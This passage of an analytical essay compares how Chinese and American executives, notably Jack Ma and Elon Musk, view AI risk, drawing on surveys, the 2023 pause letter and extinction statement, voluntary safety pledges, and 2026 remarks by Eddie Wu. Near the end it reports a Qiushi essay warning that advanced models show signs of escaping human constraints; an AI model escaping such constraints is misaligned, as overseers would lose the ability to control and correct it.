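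Self-interest explains Musk's proposed remedy better than it explains his fear, because he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, two years before Neuralink existed. Ma's dislike of regulation closely matches Alibaba's interests. He told the Paris audience that Alibaba had been able to grow fast because Chinese officials did not yet know how to regulate the internet, and Caixin noted that much of its business relied on using customers' data. But Alibaba had no obvious need for its chairman to say that people can't make anything smarter than themselves. The company no longer makes that claim, which implies a limit on the AI it sells.

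The state's role is harder to judge. According to Tan's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, President Xi Jinping had sent the first Shanghai conference a letter of congratulations stressing the benefits of developing AI. A cheerful speech was the safe choice for a Chinese businessman, but Pony Ma's speech shows that it was not the only one, although he presented his concern as an appeal for cooperation between countries. Yicai Global's *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (2019) quotes him warning that "technological disconnection" would harm the whole human race. That warning was also convenient for a Chinese technology company during a trade war.

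Musk had as much reason as Ma to please the hosts, and he tried to. He praised the builders of his factory, called China the world leader in environmental sustainability, and admired its private rocket companies. He said nothing about what governments might do with AI, although he had earlier presented Neuralink as protection against a government monopoly on it. The American companies at the conference were there to do business too. The South China Morning Post named Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Qualcomm among nearly 300 that sent executives.

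### What surveys can and can't add

Ordinary people in China and the United States did differ in the direction that the popular reading suggests. Gallup's 2019 World Risk Poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation asked people whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm their country over the next 20 years. The Oxford researchers Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) analysed the answers of 154,195 people in 142 countries in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*. In China, 59% expected AI to mostly help, 9% expected it to mostly harm, and about a third chose neither. In North America, 47% expected it to mostly harm.

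The polling company Ipsos later asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It surveyed 19,504 adults in 28 countries at the end of 2021 and 23,685 in 32 countries in the spring of 2024.

| Survey | Statement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | AI will mostly harm | 9% | 47% (North America) |
| Ipsos, 2021 | More benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% |
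| Ipsos, 2024 | More benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 39% |

The gap is too large to be sampling error, but the surveys may exaggerate it somewhat. Ipsos conducts them online and cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a national priority to a pollster.

Somebody who likes a translation app can agree that AI products do more good than harm and still think that a superintelligence would be a disaster. When Yann LeCun compared the two cultures at the Paris conference, he said that people in the West were horrified by facial recognition in China, while "the Chinese population finds that kind of normal". That is a real difference in attitudes to AI, but it concerns surveillance, not whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

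Even a perfect survey of the public would be a poor guide to the views of executives, who know more about the technology and own far more of it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts based in the United States the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. That gap of 39 percentage points is nearly as wide as the gap between China and the United States in the Ipsos surveys. On this evidence, an American executive who builds AI is likely to be much more hopeful about it than the average American, as Zuckerberg, Schmidt and Bezos were.

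Two men are also a very small sample. Even if Ma and Musk had been picked at random from the public in their countries, their disagreement would be weak evidence of a national difference. In the 2021 figures, 78% of Chinese people and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks, so the chance of picking a Chinese person who did and an American who didn't is 0.78 × 0.65, or about 51%. If the share were 56.5% in both countries, the chance would be 0.565 × 0.435, or about 25%. Such a pair is therefore only about twice as likely if the national difference is real. Nor were the two picked at random, since Musk was already famous for his warnings and the organizers of an opening ceremony had reason to choose speakers who disagreed.

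### From the pause letter to extinction

The picture of a fearful America fits 2023 much better than 2019. In February 2023, Nadella told CBS that "runaway A.I., if it happens, is a real problem", as Fortune (2023) reported, but he remained hopeful that people could guide it. In March, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Gates said he was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands but did not support a pause, another Fortune article (2023) reported.

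Schmidt also opposed the pause. He had been concerned about the risks of AI, but thought stopping would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023). In 2018 he had argued from the technology's benefits, and now he argued from competition between countries. Someone who fears AI a great deal can make the new argument, so opposing a pause no longer indicated confidence in AI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (a Briton based in London) and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Gates, who had told people in 2017 not to feel that the problem was imminent, also signed. Zuckerberg did not sign, and Musk was not among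 the first signers.

It isn't clear how to interpret fear in people who keep building what they fear. Some critics thought the statement was partly an advertisement, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Others suspected that the big laboratories wanted rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow. Shi had the same kinds of suspicion about Musk and Neuralink. A simpler explanation, at least for Altman, is that he meant it, as he had been saying this since 2015, when he had much less to sell.

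The statement also had Chinese signatories, but they were academics. They included Yi Zeng, who had drafted the Beijing principles, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had been Baidu's president when it joined the Partnership on AI and had since moved to Tsinghua University. Twelve days before the statement came out, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a conference in Tianjin that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023). Li had called for ethics research in 2019, so he seems to have grown more confident about AI while several American executives grew less so. This may have been partly because he had just released a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

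Chinese companies made safety promises soon afterwards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to define which risks from their most advanced models would be intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments organised by the industry alliance that had drafted the 2019 pledge. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Both sets of promises were voluntary and carried no penalty, so although they show that executives in the two countries found similar wording acceptable, they are weak evidence of how those executives would behave under pressure.

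### Alibaba and the Communist Party in 2026

Eddie Wu, who became Alibaba's chief executive in 2023, has dropped the most distinctive part of Ma's argument. In September 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence was now certain and that the company was aiming beyond it, for superintelligence. A year later, on 22 September 2026, he forecast at Alibaba's annual conference in Hangzhou that machine thinking would exceed human thinking 1,000-fold.

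That figure seems to refer to how much thinking machines will do, rather than how smart they will be. In Yicai Global's report, Wu estimates that machines do less than 3% of all thinking today and will eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work, the same share he says they already do of physical work. Machines would then do 999 times as much thinking as people, which is presumably where the 1,000 comes from. The same arithmetic explains a puzzling sentence in which machines' share grows by "tens of thousands of times". A share of 3% can't grow more than about 33 times, but the ratio of machine thinking to human thinking would rise from 3:97 to 999:1, an increase of about 32,000 times.

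Ma could in principle accept the 1,000, since a million pocket calculators do more arithmetic than any mathematician without being smarter than one. He would have more trouble with the rest of the speech, in which Wu predicted millions of AI scientists and experts in every field and said that top-level thinking would change from a luxury into a commodity.

Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, now agrees with Musk about what machines can do, but still agrees with Ma about what they will do to people. He ended his speech by saying that "the more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become", and that machines would leave people more time to appreciate "the beauty of life". Ma had promised Musk much the same, including time for karaoke. Wu's optimism also clearly suits Alibaba's business. He used the speech to introduce a chip with three times the computing power of its predecessor, and to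 announce that Alibaba's data centres would grow to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. A company investing on that scale needs customers to believe that demand for AI will be enormous and that they have no reason to fear it.

American executives are still divided. In May 2026 Bezos called warnings of massive job losses "dead wrong", according to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos* (2026). He had said much the same in 2018. Amodei had warned a year earlier, in 2025, that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Musk had decided by 2026 to be optimistic. A debate between Wu and Amodei would show roughly the old contrast between China and America, but Wu and Bezos would have little to disagree about.

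The gloomiest Chinese statement of the year came from the Communist Party, whose theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay in November 2026 on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

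*Qiushi* tells officials what the leadership takes seriously, so the essay is better evidence about the Chinese state than any executive's speech. It doesn't establish that Chinese policy will change, since the party also wants China to lead the world in AI, and a warning about other countries' models can be used to argue for a larger Chinese role in writing the rules. But an official journal had now printed a warning close to Musk's earlier ones and stronger than anything he said about AI on stage in Shanghai. Yicai's account of Wu's speech two months earlier contains no such warning, though Wu was launching a chip at the time.
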